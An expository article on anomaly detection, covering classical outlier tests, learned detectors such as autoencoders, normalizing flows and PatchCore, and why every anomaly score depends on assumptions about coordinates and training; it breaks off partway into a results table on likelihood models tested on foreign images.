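# Do AI anomaly detectors inherit their idea of the unexpected from training, and can that be audited?

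## From outlier tests to learned detectors

Anomaly detection is the search for observations that depart from some normal pattern. Banks apply it to card payments, factories to photographs of finished parts, and network operators to login records. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) traces formal definitions of "discordant observations" back to the 19th century. For most of the time since then, a detector was a formula with a list of the conditions under which it works.

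Many detectors today are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions whose internal numbers, called weights, are adjusted on examples during training. Such a network gives an input a high score when the input differs from the patterns it learned in training. Nobody writes these patterns down. They depend on which examples the developers collected, the design of the network and the format of its inputs. A person affected by a flag, such as a cardholder whose payment is blocked, usually has access to none of these. Finding out whether an outsider can recover that dependence requires an audit, which is a test, by someone other than the detector itself, of what its flags depend on and whom its errors affect.

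### Four words for the unexpected

Ruff and colleagues define an anomaly as any input whose probability density, under the distribution of normal inputs, is at or below some small threshold. Outside a few areas such as physics, nobody knows that distribution, so a detector has to estimate it from examples.

Some writers subdivide anomalies by where they came from. If cats are normal, a dog is an anomaly in the narrow sense, because it comes from a different distribution. A LaPerm, a rare breed of cat, is an outlier because it is improbable but still a cat. A breed that did not exist when the examples were collected is a novelty, and what counts as normal has changed. An out-of-distribution input is one from a different source than the training data. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) traces that term to 2017 work on classifiers. A typical test trains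 a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then feeds it pictures of house numbers. *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022) defines the term more narrowly, as an input that belongs to none of the training classes, and notes that some studies use all four terms interchangeably.

How an analyst handles an odd input depends on its origin: they may delete a measurement error, investigate a fraud, or retrain the model on a new breed. The origin matters much less for detection, because outliers, anomalies and novelties all fall where normal inputs are improbable, so the same methods can find them.

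Detection depends on the reference set, the examples treated as normal. Outlier detection, as Yang and colleagues define it, has no separate training stage. All the observations are available at once, and the majority of them defines normality. In the other tasks, the training data define normality before new inputs arrive. Anyone who has the data for an outlier test therefore has the whole standard of comparison, whereas the user of a trained detector may never have seen the training set that provides it.

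Anomalies also range from low-level changes in texture, such as a cut in a carpet, to differences in what an image shows, such as a dog among cats. Ruff and colleagues give the example of a white cat that is closer, pixel by pixel, to a pale dog than to the other cats. A detector that compares pixels can easily pick out the wrong animal.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Nearly every detector computes an anomaly score, a number that is higher for inputs the detector rates as more unusual, and flags any input that scores at or above a threshold. The false positive rate is the share of normal inputs that get flagged. Lowering the threshold catches more anomalies but raises the false positive rate, and the right balance depends on practical consequences that the statistics don't measure. For example, a bank with a fixed number of fraud analysts can review only a limited number of cases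 a day, and a card company that blocks cards automatically angers a customer each time it blocks one by mistake.

To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers usually report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal input. Suppose three normal inputs score 1, 2 and 4 and two anomalies score 3 and 5. The anomaly scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Flagging every score of 4 or more would catch one of the two anomalies and wrongly flag one of the three normal inputs. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A value far below 0.5 means the detector consistently ranks the anomalies as more normal than the normal inputs.

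The AUROC doesn't indicate where to set the threshold, and it makes detectors look better than they are when anomalies are rare. If one payment in 10,000 is fraudulent, a detector with an excellent AUROC can still have a false positive rate of 1%, which produces about a hundred false alarms for every fraud.

### Grubbs's test and masking

Grubbs's test, which the statistician Frank Grubbs published in 1950, is about as simple as a formal outlier test gets. It applies to one list of numbers. NIST's *Grubbs' Test for Outliers*, a page in the statistics handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the two hypotheses (no outliers, or exactly one) and the condition that the data approximately follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The statistic is the largest distance from the mean, in units of the sample standard deviation:

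G = max |xᵢ − x̄| / s

Take the list 10, 10, 11, 9, 10, 11, 9, 10, 10, 15. The mean is 10.5 and the standard deviation 1.72. The farthest value is 15, at a distance of 4.5, so G is 2.62. The critical value for N numbers at significance level α is

(N − 1)/√N × √( t² / (N − 2 + t²) )

where t is the point that a t distribution with N − 2 degrees of freedom exceeds with probability α/(2N). The division by 2N is there because any of the N values could turn out to be the farthest, on either side. For ten values at the 5% level, t is 3.83 and the critical value is 2.29. Since 2.62 is larger, the test flags the 15.

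The 5% means that when all ten values come from one normal distribution, the test will falsely flag a value in about 5% of such lists. It can flag only one value per list, so it falsely flags roughly one value in 200.

If one of the 10s becomes a second 15, the mean rises to 11, the standard deviation rises to 2.21, and G falls to 1.81, so the test flags neither 15. The two 15s pull the mean towards themselves and inflate the standard deviation that G divides by, an effect statisticians call masking. However extreme they are, two equal outliers on the same side among ten values can never raise G above 1.90, so the test would also miss two entries of a million.

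NIST's *Generalized ESD Test for Outliers* describes a classical remedy, the extreme studentized deviate (ESD) test, which needs only an upper bound on the number of outliers. The test computes a statistic, removes the value farthest from the mean, and repeats this on the remaining values up to the bound, comparing each statistic with its own critical value. The number of outliers is the number of the last comparison in which the statistic exceeds its critical value. For the list above, with a bound of two, the first statistic is 1.81, below its critical value of 2.29. After one 15 is removed, the second is 2.45, above its critical value of 2.22, so the test declares both 15s outliers. Someone still has to suspect that there might be two outliers to set that bound. NIST's *Grubbs Test* also warns of the opposite error, swamping, in which a test for two outliers flags an ordinary value along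 with a single real outlier.

On the same page, NIST warns that if the data are not normal, the test may detect the non-normality rather than an outlier, so it advises checking for normality first. A simpler rule, which flags every value more than three standard deviations from the mean, shows how large the effect can be. It flags 0.27% of normally distributed values. Waiting times often follow an exponential distribution, where the same rule flags 1.8% of values, nearly seven times as many, even though nothing is wrong with the data.

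### Distances and random cuts

Real inputs rarely consist of one number. Three older methods handle many features at once, and all three reappear in learned detectors.

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input x lies from the mean μ of the reference set, allowing for the features' spread and correlations: D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ), where the covariance matrix Σ records how each pair of features varies together. Suppose two features, such as height and arm span, each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 after rescaling, with a correlation of 0.9. Someone two standard deviations above average on both has a D² of 4.2, while someone two above on one and two below on the other has a D² of 80, although each measurement alone is equally ordinary. As Ruff and colleagues explain, using this distance is equivalent to fitting a multivariate normal distribution and computing the log-likelihood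 of the input, so the bell-curve assumption of Grubbs's test carries over. The test's benefit also carries over, because under that assumption D² follows a known distribution, with a 5% cut-off of 5.99 for two features. Masking remains a problem because outliers in the reference set distort both the mean and the covariance matrix.

Nearest-neighbour detectors score an input by its distance to its k-th nearest neighbour in the reference set, without assuming a bell curve. They do assume, as *Text-ADBench* (2025) states, that anomalies lie in sparser regions than normal data. The choice of k is an assumption too. In the list with two 15s, every value scores zero when k is 1, because each has a duplicate. When k is 2, both 15s score 4 and nothing else scores above 1. In effect, k limits how many similar anomalies can occur together before their closeness to one another makes them look normal.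 The unit of measurement also matters, because a feature with a wide range of values can dominate the distance and hide a deviation in the others.

An isolation forest, which Fei Tony Liu, Kai Ming Ting and Zhi-Hua Zhou proposed in 2008, doesn't require an assumed distribution or a distance measure. It picks a feature at random, cuts the data at a random value between that feature's minimum and maximum, and repeats this on each side until every point is alone or grouped only with identical points. Points far from the rest usually take few cuts to isolate. In the list with a single 15, the first cut falls between 9 and 15, and with probability two in three it lands above 11 and isolates the 15 immediately. Separating the 10s from their neighbours takes at least two cuts. The method builds many random trees, averages the number of cuts for each point x across them, and converts that average,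 h(x), to a score, 2^(−h(x)/c), where c is the average number expected for a sample of that size. Scores near 1 indicate anomalies, and scores well below 0.5 indicate normal points. The method assumes that anomalies are few and have feature values very different from the rest.

### Three ways to learn what is normal

All of these methods work on features that somebody chose in advance. According to *CEDL* (2025), this limits how well they capture complex, high-dimensional inputs. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours contains 150,528 numbers, none of which means much by itself. Deep methods learn the features along with what counts as normal, or take the features from another network. *Multi-Modal Anomaly Detection* (2026), a survey, lists reconstruction error, likelihood, and distance to a set of normal examples as the usual scores for such models.

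An autoencoder supplies the reconstruction error. It consists of an encoder, which compresses an input into a short list of numbers, and a decoder, which rebuilds the input from that list. Training passes normal examples through both and adjusts the weights to shrink the squared difference between what goes in and what comes out. The list is too short to hold every detail, so the weights come to preserve whatever the training examples have in common. A new input then takes the same route, and its anomaly score is the squared difference that remains:

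s(x) = ‖x − decoder(encoder(x))‖²

Ideally, an autoencoder trained on intact screws rebuilds a scratched screw without the scratch, and the missing scratch shows up as error.

Autoencoder detectors assume that anomalies are harder to rebuild than normal examples, and Bouman and Heskes (2025) prove in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* that this assumption can fail. Their argument is easiest to follow for an autoencoder with purely linear layers, which finds the flat surface that best fits the data and projects each input onto it, exactly as the much older technique of principal component analysis (PCA) does. The score then measures distance from the surface and ignores distance along it. If the normal examples lie on the diagonal between (1, 1) and (3, 3), the point (1000, 1000) gets a score of zero because it is on the same line, while the much closer point (2, 3) gets a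 positive score because it is off the line.

Practical autoencoders are not linear, but most use units called ReLUs, which make the network behave linearly beyond the edge of the training data, and similar holes can appear there. Bouman and Heskes trained one on the handwritten digits 4, 5 and 7, then searched for failures. They found an image resembling none of the three digits that the network rebuilt with an error of 0.014, compared with 8.47 for the best-rebuilt training image. The effect depended on the random starting weights and the choice of digits, so many autoencoders may be free of it, but a faulty one can appear to work on every input its owner tries.

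A density model estimates the likelihood of each input directly. One common design, the normalizing flow, is a chain of reversible transformations f that turns inputs into points of a simple distribution, typically a normal one. The likelihood of an input follows from the change-of-variables formula,

log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det J(x)|

in which p_z is the density of the simple distribution and the last term corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes space around x. Training raises the likelihood of the training examples. Because total probability has to equal 1, a gain there means a loss somewhere else, and the hope is that anomalies bear it. The anomaly score is the negative log-likelihood. For a model that assigns probabilities to separate events this quantity is the surprisal: an event of probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, one of probability 1/1,024 has 10. A language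 model that gives a probability to each next word scores text in just this way, with surprisals adding up along the sentence.

The training examples do not determine where a model puts the rest of its probability, so that depends on the model's design. Ruff and colleagues fitted a flow called RealNVP to 1,000 noisy points that form two separate crescents. The fitted density joined the crescents, which they trace to the type of layer RealNVP uses. On images, flows often assign high likelihood to anomalous inputs, and tests for this failure have their own literature.

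Feature-distance detectors reuse a network trained for another purpose. *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Roth, Pemula and colleagues, 2021) introduced the best-known one, PatchCore, for factory inspection. PatchCore uses an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, without changing its weights. It runs each picture of a defect-free part through the classifier and takes the activations, the numbers that the network computes internally, from the middle layers. It averages these over small neighbourhoods, so that each patch of the picture becomes a vector, and stores the vectors in a memory bank, which is its reference set. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) reports 784 patches per picture and about 200,000 vectors for a product with 200 to 300 training pictures. PatchCore then thins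 the bank while keeping every discarded vector close to one that stays.

PatchCore scores a new picture by nearest-neighbour search. It measures the distance from each patch to the closest vector in the bank and uses the largest distance as the picture's score, after increasing it if that closest vector is itself rare. A single odd patch is therefore enough to flag the picture. On MVTec AD, a benchmark of 5,354 photographs of 15 products and materials, PatchCore reached an AUROC of up to 0.996.

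This recipe is still in use, and detectors often combine classical outlier tests with deep networks. *SuperADD* (2026) searches memory banks for nearest neighbours, using features from a newer image network called DINOv3, and gets results competitive with the state of the art. *Mahalanobis PatchCore* (2026) first rescales the patch vectors by their covariance, so that the ordinary distance between them becomes a Mahalanobis distance. Deep one-class classification, a related method, trains its own network to map normal examples close to a central point and uses the distance from that point as the score. According to *SetAD* (2025), Deep Isolation Forest makes its cuts on learned features instead of the raw data.

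### The training prior

The training prior is everything a detector brings from training to a new input. It consists of the training data, the inductive bias and the representation. The inductive bias is what a learning method tends to learn because of its design, whatever the data. The representation is the form in which the detector receives or encodes an input.

The most obvious influence is the training data. An ordinary 3 is an anomaly to an autoencoder trained on the digits 4, 5 and 7. Contamination of the training set also matters. Bouman and Heskes cite several studies in which autoencoders easily reconstructed anomalies that had slipped into the training set, which is a modern form of masking.

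Changing a detector's design while keeping its training data the same reveals its inductive bias. Bouman and Heskes fitted small autoencoders to the same cloud of points. With ReLUs, the region of near-perfect reconstruction extended well outside the cloud. With sigmoids, an older kind of unit whose output levels off at both ends, it stopped about where the data did. The ReLU network would therefore accept an input beyond the cloud that the sigmoid network would flag as an anomaly.

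An anomaly score can reflect only the differences that the detector's input representation includes. A daily mean temperature below freezing is normal in Antarctica but anomalous in the Amazon rainforest, and a detector that receives the temperature without the location cannot distinguish the two cases, however much data it trains on.

In practice the parts overlap. PatchCore's representation was itself learned from other training data, the ImageNet photographs, which people collected for a different purpose. Roth and colleagues avoid the classifier's last layers because the features there are too biased towards distinguishing ImageNet's categories. They describe the middle layers as having minimal bias of this kind, which does not mean none. An auditor who inspected only the 200 or 300 factory pictures would miss any bias that remains.

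The word "prior" also has an older meaning in Bayes' theorem, where it is a probability distribution p(θ) over an unknown quantity θ, chosen before the data D arrive. The theorem converts it into a posterior distribution, p(θ | D) ∝ p(D | θ) p(θ). A training prior, by contrast, need not be a probability distribution, exists only once training is over, and in most detectors has no rule for updating it when a new input arrives. Both kinds of prior are in place before the new evidence. A few detectors also have a Bayesian prior. Of the roughly thirty methods that Ruff and colleagues tabulate, they class three as fully Bayesian, and a few more place a prior on hidden variables only. The standard autoencoder, the normalizing flow and deep one-class classification are in neither group, but all three have a training prior.

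### How the two families compare

The assumption behind Grubbs's test fits in one sentence, which NIST prints next to the formula. *SetAD* describes the assumptions behind unsupervised detectors as strong and often implicit, and gives low density and high reconstruction error as examples. Classical methods can have implicit assumptions too. Kernel density estimation places a small bump of probability on every training example and adds the bumps up. According to Ruff and colleagues, it implicitly treats anomalies as equally likely everywhere, and users are seldom told this. The more important difference between Grubbs's test and a learned detector is how much a reader can predict from the stated assumptions. Even if a developer publishes the width of an autoencoder's bottleneck and the type of its units, a reader can't work out from these which odd inputs it will miss.

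The false alarm rate of a classical test comes from theory. The user picks a rate, such as 5%, and the t distribution gives the critical value without further data. This works only if the data follow a bell curve, and the waiting times above show how far off the stated rate can be when they don't. A raw score from a neural network has no such scale. To interpret a PatchCore distance of 3, someone has to score a batch of normal examples and set a threshold, such as the value that 95% of them stay below. Those examples must be new to the detector. Pictures that went into the memory bank match their own entries, so their distances are too small, and a threshold based on them would produce far too many alarms. Conformal p-values make this procedure rigorous. They don't require the scores to follow any particular curve, which is an advantage over Grubbs's test, but they do require future normal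 inputs to resemble the held-out ones.

On the number of dimensions, learned methods have the edge, though a less secure one than their reputation suggests. Grubbs's test handles one dimension. The Mahalanobis distance handles more, but the covariance matrix for even a 28-by-28-pixel digit has 307,720 separate entries to estimate. For kernel density estimation and its kin, the number of examples required for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Ruff and colleagues ran both families on the same images. In one experiment they trained on clean handwritten digits and tested whether the scores separated clean digits from corrupted ones. In the other they trained on defect-free products from MVTec AD and tested on defective ones. A selection of the AUROCs:

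| Test | Gaussian (Mahalanobis) | Kernel density | Autoencoder | Deep one-class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, brightness changed | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.137 |
| Digits, fog added | 1.000 | 0.621 | 1.000 | 0.174 |
| Digits, motion blur | 0.381 | 0.081 | 0.951 | 0.707 |
| Digits, rescaled | 0.075 | 0.050 | 0.404 | 0.798 |
| Carpet defects | 0.488 | 0.348 | 0.368 | 0.906 |
| Tile defects | 0.685 | 0.689 | 0.518 | 0.965 |
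| Grid defects | 0.606 | 0.717 | 0.746 | 0.524 |

The old Gaussian model detects a change of brightness without error, while the deep one-class network usually ranks the altered digits as more normal than the clean ones. On rescaled digits and on carpets, the deep one-class network does better than the Gaussian. The autoencoder, also a deep method, does worse on carpets than both the Gaussian and guessing. Ruff and colleagues see an advantage for deep methods on the more complex tasks, where the anomaly lies in what the picture shows, but find no method that is best on all tasks. *Text-ADBench* notes that performance generally depends on how well the data fit a method's assumptions. The failures in the table are hard to predict from a description of the method, whether classical or deep.

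Finally, the methods differ in how much a reader can check. Anyone with the ten numbers can redo Grubbs's test on paper, plot the data to see whether a bell curve is plausible, and dispute the result on either ground. With PatchCore, a user can look up the patch that caused a flag and the closest stored patch, and judge whether the two really differ. It is harder to check why the features put them far apart, because that depends on all the weights of a classifier trained on ImageNet. With an autoencoder, a user can compare the input with its reconstruction, but this only explains the flags that occur. Anomalies that the autoencoder reconstructs well raise no flag, so nobody has a reason to look at them. Bouman and Heskes recommend searching for these by generating artificial inputs from the compressed space and looking for ones that are plainly abnormal but score low. In their examples the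 compressed space had two dimensions, and a simple grid search was enough. They suggest an optimisation method for larger spaces but did not try it.

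## Mathematical arguments that every anomaly score rests on assumptions

Le Lan and Dinh (2020) show in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that even a detector that knows the density exactly needs a further assumption before it can rank inputs by how anomalous they are. The failures in the previous section, where an autoencoder left holes beyond its data and a flow joined two crescents that it should have kept apart, look like failures of training. Enough data and a flexible enough network might make the estimated density accurate, but they would not remove the need for this assumption.

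### Density depends on the coordinates

A density is probability per unit of length, area or volume, so it changes when someone records the same objects on a different scale. If y = f(x) and f is invertible, then

p_Y(y) = p_X(x) / |f′(x)|

Where f stretches the scale, the same probability is spread over a greater length, so the density falls. With several features, the determinant from the formula for normalizing flows replaces f′(x).

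Suppose a workshop makes rods with a square cross-section, and their width x, in centimetres, has density 2x between 0 and 1. Thin rods are rarer than thick ones, so a density detector ranks a rod of width 0.1 as more anomalous than one of width 0.9. If the workshop records the cross-sectional area x² instead, the density is divided by the slope of x², which is 2x. The density becomes 2x/2x = 1 for every rod, so the detector ranks them all equally. If the workshop records x⁴, which is proportional to the rod's stiffness against bending, the density becomes 2x/(4x³) = 1/(2x²), and the original ranking is reversed.

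| Quantity recorded | Density at x = 0.1 | Density at x = 0.9 | Rods among the 5% with lowest density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width, x | 0.2 | 1.8 | Narrower than 0.22 |
| Area, x² | 1 | 1 | No ranking |
| Stiffness, x⁴ | 50 | 0.62 | Wider than 0.97 |

All three inspectors have the same rods and know the rods' distribution exactly, and each could calculate the other two figures from their own. The first and third inspectors each flag 5% of the rods, but they flag none of the same ones.

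Le Lan and Dinh start from the principle that, with unlimited data and network capacity, whether an object is an anomaly shouldn't depend on which of several equivalent descriptions the detector receives. They then prove that density scores can violate this principle. If the data's density p(x) is positive everywhere, then for any continuous score s(x) that stays above some positive number, there are coordinates in which the density of every point equals s(x). Constructing them requires changing only one feature, by stretching its scale at each point by the factor p(x)/s(x). The stiffness of the rods is an example, with s(x) = 1/(2x²).

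Le Lan and Dinh prove that mapping data to a distribution fixed in advance, as normalizing flows do, doesn't free an anomaly score from assumptions when there are two or more features. For any two points, some invertible map exchanges their densities while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. For example, a disc evenly filled with points can be twisted so that its inner part rotates by half a turn and each ring further out rotates a little less, down to zero at the rim. The disc is still evenly filled, but opposite points in the inner part have traded places.

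Some researchers test for typicality instead, checking whether an input's log-density is close to the average for the distribution. They do this because the point of highest density in high dimensions can be far from nearly all the data. With 100 independent standard normal features, the density is highest at the origin, yet nearly every point lies at a distance of about 10 from it, so a typicality test flags the origin. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object that nothing singles out distance as the quantity to check. One could equally check the average of the 100 features, which should be near 0. The origin passes that check, but the point with every feature equal to 1 is ten standard deviations out, even though it lies at the typical distance of 10 from the origin. In coordinates where the density is the same everywhere,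 like the area of the rods, a typicality test accepts everything.

Density can also mislead in commonly used coordinates, not just in contrived constructions like these. Le Lan and Dinh generated 15,625 coloured pixels, nearly all of them close to black, with about one in a thousand white and about one in ten thousand a particular dark grey. A person looking at the picture would pick out the white pixels, but they have the same density as the black ones because they occupy a region of colour space a thousand times smaller. Density flags only the dark grey pixels, which are hard to tell from black.

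Particle physics provides a realistic test. Kasieczka, Mastandrea and colleagues (2022), in *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations*, used simulated proton collisions, which produce sprays of particles called jets. Physicists often describe a collision by the masses of its two leading jets, and often take the logarithms of these masses before training a network. Kasieczka and colleagues estimated the density of ordinary collisions with a normalizing flow, once using the masses and once using their logarithms, and selected the 1% most anomalous collisions each time. The two selections shared only about 20% of their collisions. More recently, *Model-Agnostic Signal Discovery with Machine Learning* (2026) treats the choice of representation and pre-processing as part of what determines which anomalies an outlier method can find, which is evidence that the field now recognizes this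 dependence.

### What low density assumes about anomalies

Suppose we knew both the density p(x) of normal inputs and the density q(x) of anomalies. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published a theorem in 1933 showing that flagging the inputs with the largest ratio q(x)/p(x) catches at least as many anomalies as any other rule with the same false positive rate. Changing coordinates does not affect this ratio, because it divides both densities by the same factor at each point.

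A detector trained only on normal data has no estimate of q(x). If it flags inputs with low p(x), it ranks inputs exactly as the best detector would if q(x) were constant, that is, if anomalies were spread evenly over all possible inputs. What counts as "evenly" depends on the coordinates. The inspector who measures widths in effect assumes that faulty rods are equally common at every width. The one who measures stiffness assumes that they are equally common at every stiffness. In terms of width, that is a density of 4x³, so most faulty rods would be thick. Under the first assumption, the ratio is 5 for the thin rod and 0.56 for the thick one. Under the second, it is 0.02 for the thin rod and 1.62 for the thick one. Choosing coordinates for a density detector therefore means choosing an assumption about anomalies.

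A more accurate model of normal data can therefore be a worse detector. Li and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which normal inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and anomalies follow one centred on 2, both with standard deviation 1. A detector with the correct centre flags values far from 0 in either direction and has an AUROC of 0.86. If the model's centre is moved far to the left, it describes the data badly but ranks larger values as more anomalous, and its AUROC rises to 0.92, the best possible here. If the anomalies were centred on −2 instead, the accurate model would still score 0.86, but the shifted one would score 0.08.

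Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, produced the same effect with images. They treated an existing flow model as the source of normal images, so that the true density was known. They trained a second flow on 40,000 images sampled from the first, and used both to detect photographs of celebrities as anomalies. The true density had an AUROC of 0.96 and the imperfect copy 0.98.

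Zhang and colleagues also prove that, under a mild technical condition, for every score there is some set of anomalies on which it does no better than guessing. Suppose the data have two independent standard normal features and the score is the density, which depends only on distance from the origin. If each normal point is moved around its circle until it lies on the diagonal, the resulting anomalies all lie on one line, but their distances from the origin have the same distribution as before, so the AUROC is 0.5. The general proof uses the same idea. A score reduces an input with many features to one number, so some anomalies can differ from normal inputs only in the information it discards. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) uses learning theory to reach a compatible conclusion, that no guarantee holds for all distributions, and its theorems describe conditions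 under which detection can succeed.

### A cluster or the scattered points?

The problem is harder still when the anomalies are already mixed into the data. Pimentel, Monteiro and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Active Learning for Anomaly Detection*, write the density of such a dataset as

p_full(x) = (1 − λ) p_normal(x) + λ p_anom(x)

where λ is the small share of anomalies. The data reveal only the sum on the left. In general, many different pairs of normal and anomalous distributions add up to the same total, so even unlimited data wouldn't show which pair is the right one.

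Their illustration is a plot with several large groups of points, one small dense cluster and some scattered points in between. The same plot could show two different situations. The cluster could be a batch of identical frauds and the scattered points unusual but honest customers, or the cluster could be a small group of legitimate customers and the scattered points frauds. A simple model, which can represent only the large groups, would probably give the cluster high anomaly scores. A more flexible model would learn the cluster as another normal group and flag the scattered points. Choosing the size of the network therefore involves an assumption about what fraud looks like, even when the size is chosen for convenience.

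Pimentel and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. In one dataset they removed 90% of the zeros, gave the rest random labels from 1 to 9, and counted them as the anomalies. In another, the anomalies were digits that a weak classifier had misclassified, which tend to be scattered oddities. They compared a denoising autoencoder with a network that predicts each digit's label and gives a high anomaly score when it assigned the digit's given label a low probability. Neither network did well on both datasets. Among the 800 inputs each ranked as most anomalous, the autoencoder found only 30 of roughly 600 zeros, while the label predictor found just under 500. The autoencoder did well on the scattered oddities, but the label predictor did not. The random labels may have given the label predictor an extra clue about the zeros, so the gap on that dataset may not be due only to the zeros forming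 a cluster.

The proposed remedy is to have an expert supply the missing assumption about anomalies. The expert checks the ten highest-ranked inputs, the network trains on the answers, and the cycle repeats. With this feedback, both networks found nearly all the zeros within the same 800 checks.

### Detectors built from classifiers

Many detectors of out-of-distribution inputs don't estimate a density. They use a classifier trained on the normal classes and measure its confidence, or how far an input's features lie from those of the training examples. Li and colleagues argue that neither measures whether the input came from a different source. Low confidence means that the classifier doesn't clearly favor one of the labels it knows, and a large distance means that the input has unusual values for the features the classifier learned.

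Training doesn't push a classifier to learn features that its task doesn't require. Li and colleagues trained one on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Its task hadn't required telling cats from dogs, so their features overlapped almost completely, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537. Another network, trained only on cars and trucks, confidently labelled dogs as trucks. Li and colleagues also tested 14 larger networks, with ImageNet as the normal data and three foreign image collections as the anomalies. They set the threshold so that 95% of normal images passed, but when the score was the classifier's highest class probability, an average of 66.5% of the foreign images passed too. This score can also make the opposite error and flag a normal ImageNet photograph that shows several objects, because the classifier splits its probability among their labels.

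To find out how much of the failure lies in the features, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, on both normal and foreign examples. Even with features from a very large network, DINOv2 ViT-G/14, the oracle's error (1 minus its AUROC) was more than 5% on a difficult collection. They call this error irreducible, but a nonlinear classifier might do better with the same features. A larger part of the failure came from features that were irrelevant to the anomalies. Keeping only the most useful directions in feature space improved the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But finding those directions required foreign examples, and directions chosen for one collection made detection worse on others. The right distance therefore depends on the anomalies, as in the likelihood-ratio argument.

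A classifier trained with an extra class for "anything else" can still miss foreign objects that resemble its normal classes. Li and colleagues trained one with keyboards and porcupines as the normal classes and cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. It recognised bottles and cans as foreign, but not hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than they resemble cups.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) presents its findings as complementary to Li and colleagues' argument and describes a separate, removable source of failure. In one widely used benchmark, the supposedly foreign images included a class that the network had been trained on. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. Li and colleagues used different benchmarks, so the correction doesn't refute their results. But it means a bad score may reflect a mistake in how the benchmark was assembled, which an auditor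 should rule out before blaming the detector.

### How far the arguments go

Zhang and colleagues reply to Le Lan and Dinh that if normal inputs can never occur in some region, the density there is zero in all coordinates, so changing coordinates cannot make an input from that region look more normal than a real one. On this view, flows trained on CIFAR-10 are wrong when they give high likelihoods to house numbers, because sampling from CIFAR-10 would never produce a house number. The error can be very small. Suppose there are a million equally likely normal images and a hundred anomalous ones. A model that wrongly puts one ten-thousandth of its probability on the anomalies, spread evenly, gives each of them a slightly higher probability than any normal image. Its average surprisal on normal images rises by only 0.0001 nats, which is far too little to notice in an ordinary test of fit.

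Le Lan and Dinh answer that a little random noise in the images makes every density positive everywhere, and that deep density models spread some probability over all inputs anyway. Zhang and colleagues call the assumption of separate regions untestable. The assumption seems reasonable for images of house numbers but much less so for fraud, because criminals try to make payments that an honest customer could have made.

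In *GradPCA*, Seleznova, Chou and colleagues (2025) build this reply into the definition of the task. They agree that no detector is best against every kind of anomaly, so they try to find the region where normal inputs occur and flag whatever falls outside it. A rare cat breed falls inside that region, so it isn't an anomaly. A finite set of examples doesn't show where the region ends, so they add an assumption about a classifier's gradients, which record how its output would change if each weight changed slightly. For normal inputs, these gradients should lie close to a small subspace spanned by the averages for each class. The assumption may be false for a given network, but a user can read it and test it on data, which most learned detectors don't allow.

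In practice, people seldom choose coordinates blindly. Changing units, such as from centimetres to inches, doesn't affect a density ranking, because it stretches the scale equally everywhere. An engineer who recorded the fourth power of a width would probably do so because stiffness mattered. Kasieczka and colleagues conclude that the best coordinates depend on the hypothesis about the new particle, and they advise trying several. Li and colleagues make a similar point about the level of detail. If a dataset contains equal numbers of cats and dogs, but 10 breeds of cat and 1,000 of dog, a model of breeds will typically assign any dog a probability 100 times lower than any cat. A model that only distinguishes cats from dogs is more suitable for somebody looking for other animals, so the right level of detail depends on the user's purpose.

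Domain knowledge helps less with photographs, because there is no theoretical reason to treat pixel values as the right scale. Le Lan and Dinh note that manufacturers tuned film and image sensors to perform well on the "Shirley card", a reference portrait used to set colour balance, and that datasets often contain shrunk or processed images. They recommend a density ratio with an explicit background distribution in the denominator. That distribution may be a bad guess about anomalies, but other people can see it and object to it.

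None of these arguments shows that the necessary assumption comes from training data. Le Lan and Dinh give their detector the true density, so training data plays no part in their argument. A physicist who takes logarithms of the data makes the assumption before training starts, and an engineer who picks a small network makes it through the network's inductive bias. In detectors trained on artificial anomalies, the assumption is in the training data. Classical tests also make assumptions. Grubbs's test, for example, assumes that the data follow a bell curve on whatever scale the user picks.

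The arguments also don't show that the assumption does harm. Grubbs's test still flags the 15 when it is applied to the logarithms of the ten numbers in the earlier example, with a G of 2.53 instead of 2.62. For the jet masses, however, switching to logarithms replaced most of the flagged collisions. Both outcomes are mathematically possible, so anyone who wants to know how much a particular detector depends on its coordinates has to score the same inputs in both sets of coordinates and compare the flags.

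## Tests of likelihood models on foreign data

An auditor can directly test what a detector's scores depend on by giving it foreign inputs that any person could tell apart from the normal ones. The test requires access to the scores, but not to the weights or training data. In 2018 a group at DeepMind ran it on three kinds of image model that estimate likelihoods, and all three scored the foreign images as more normal than the images they had trained on.

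### The 2018 reversal

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on CIFAR-10. They measured the likelihood it assigned to new CIFAR-10 photographs and to pictures from SVHN, a collection of house numbers from Google Street View. They also trained a second Glow on FashionMNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing, and tested it on the handwritten digits of MNIST. The results are in bits per dimension, the negative base-2 logarithm of the likelihood, divided by the number of values in the picture (3,072 for CIFAR-10 and SVHN). A lower figure means a higher likelihood.

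| Training data | Training pictures | New pictures of the same kind | Foreign pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.386 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) |
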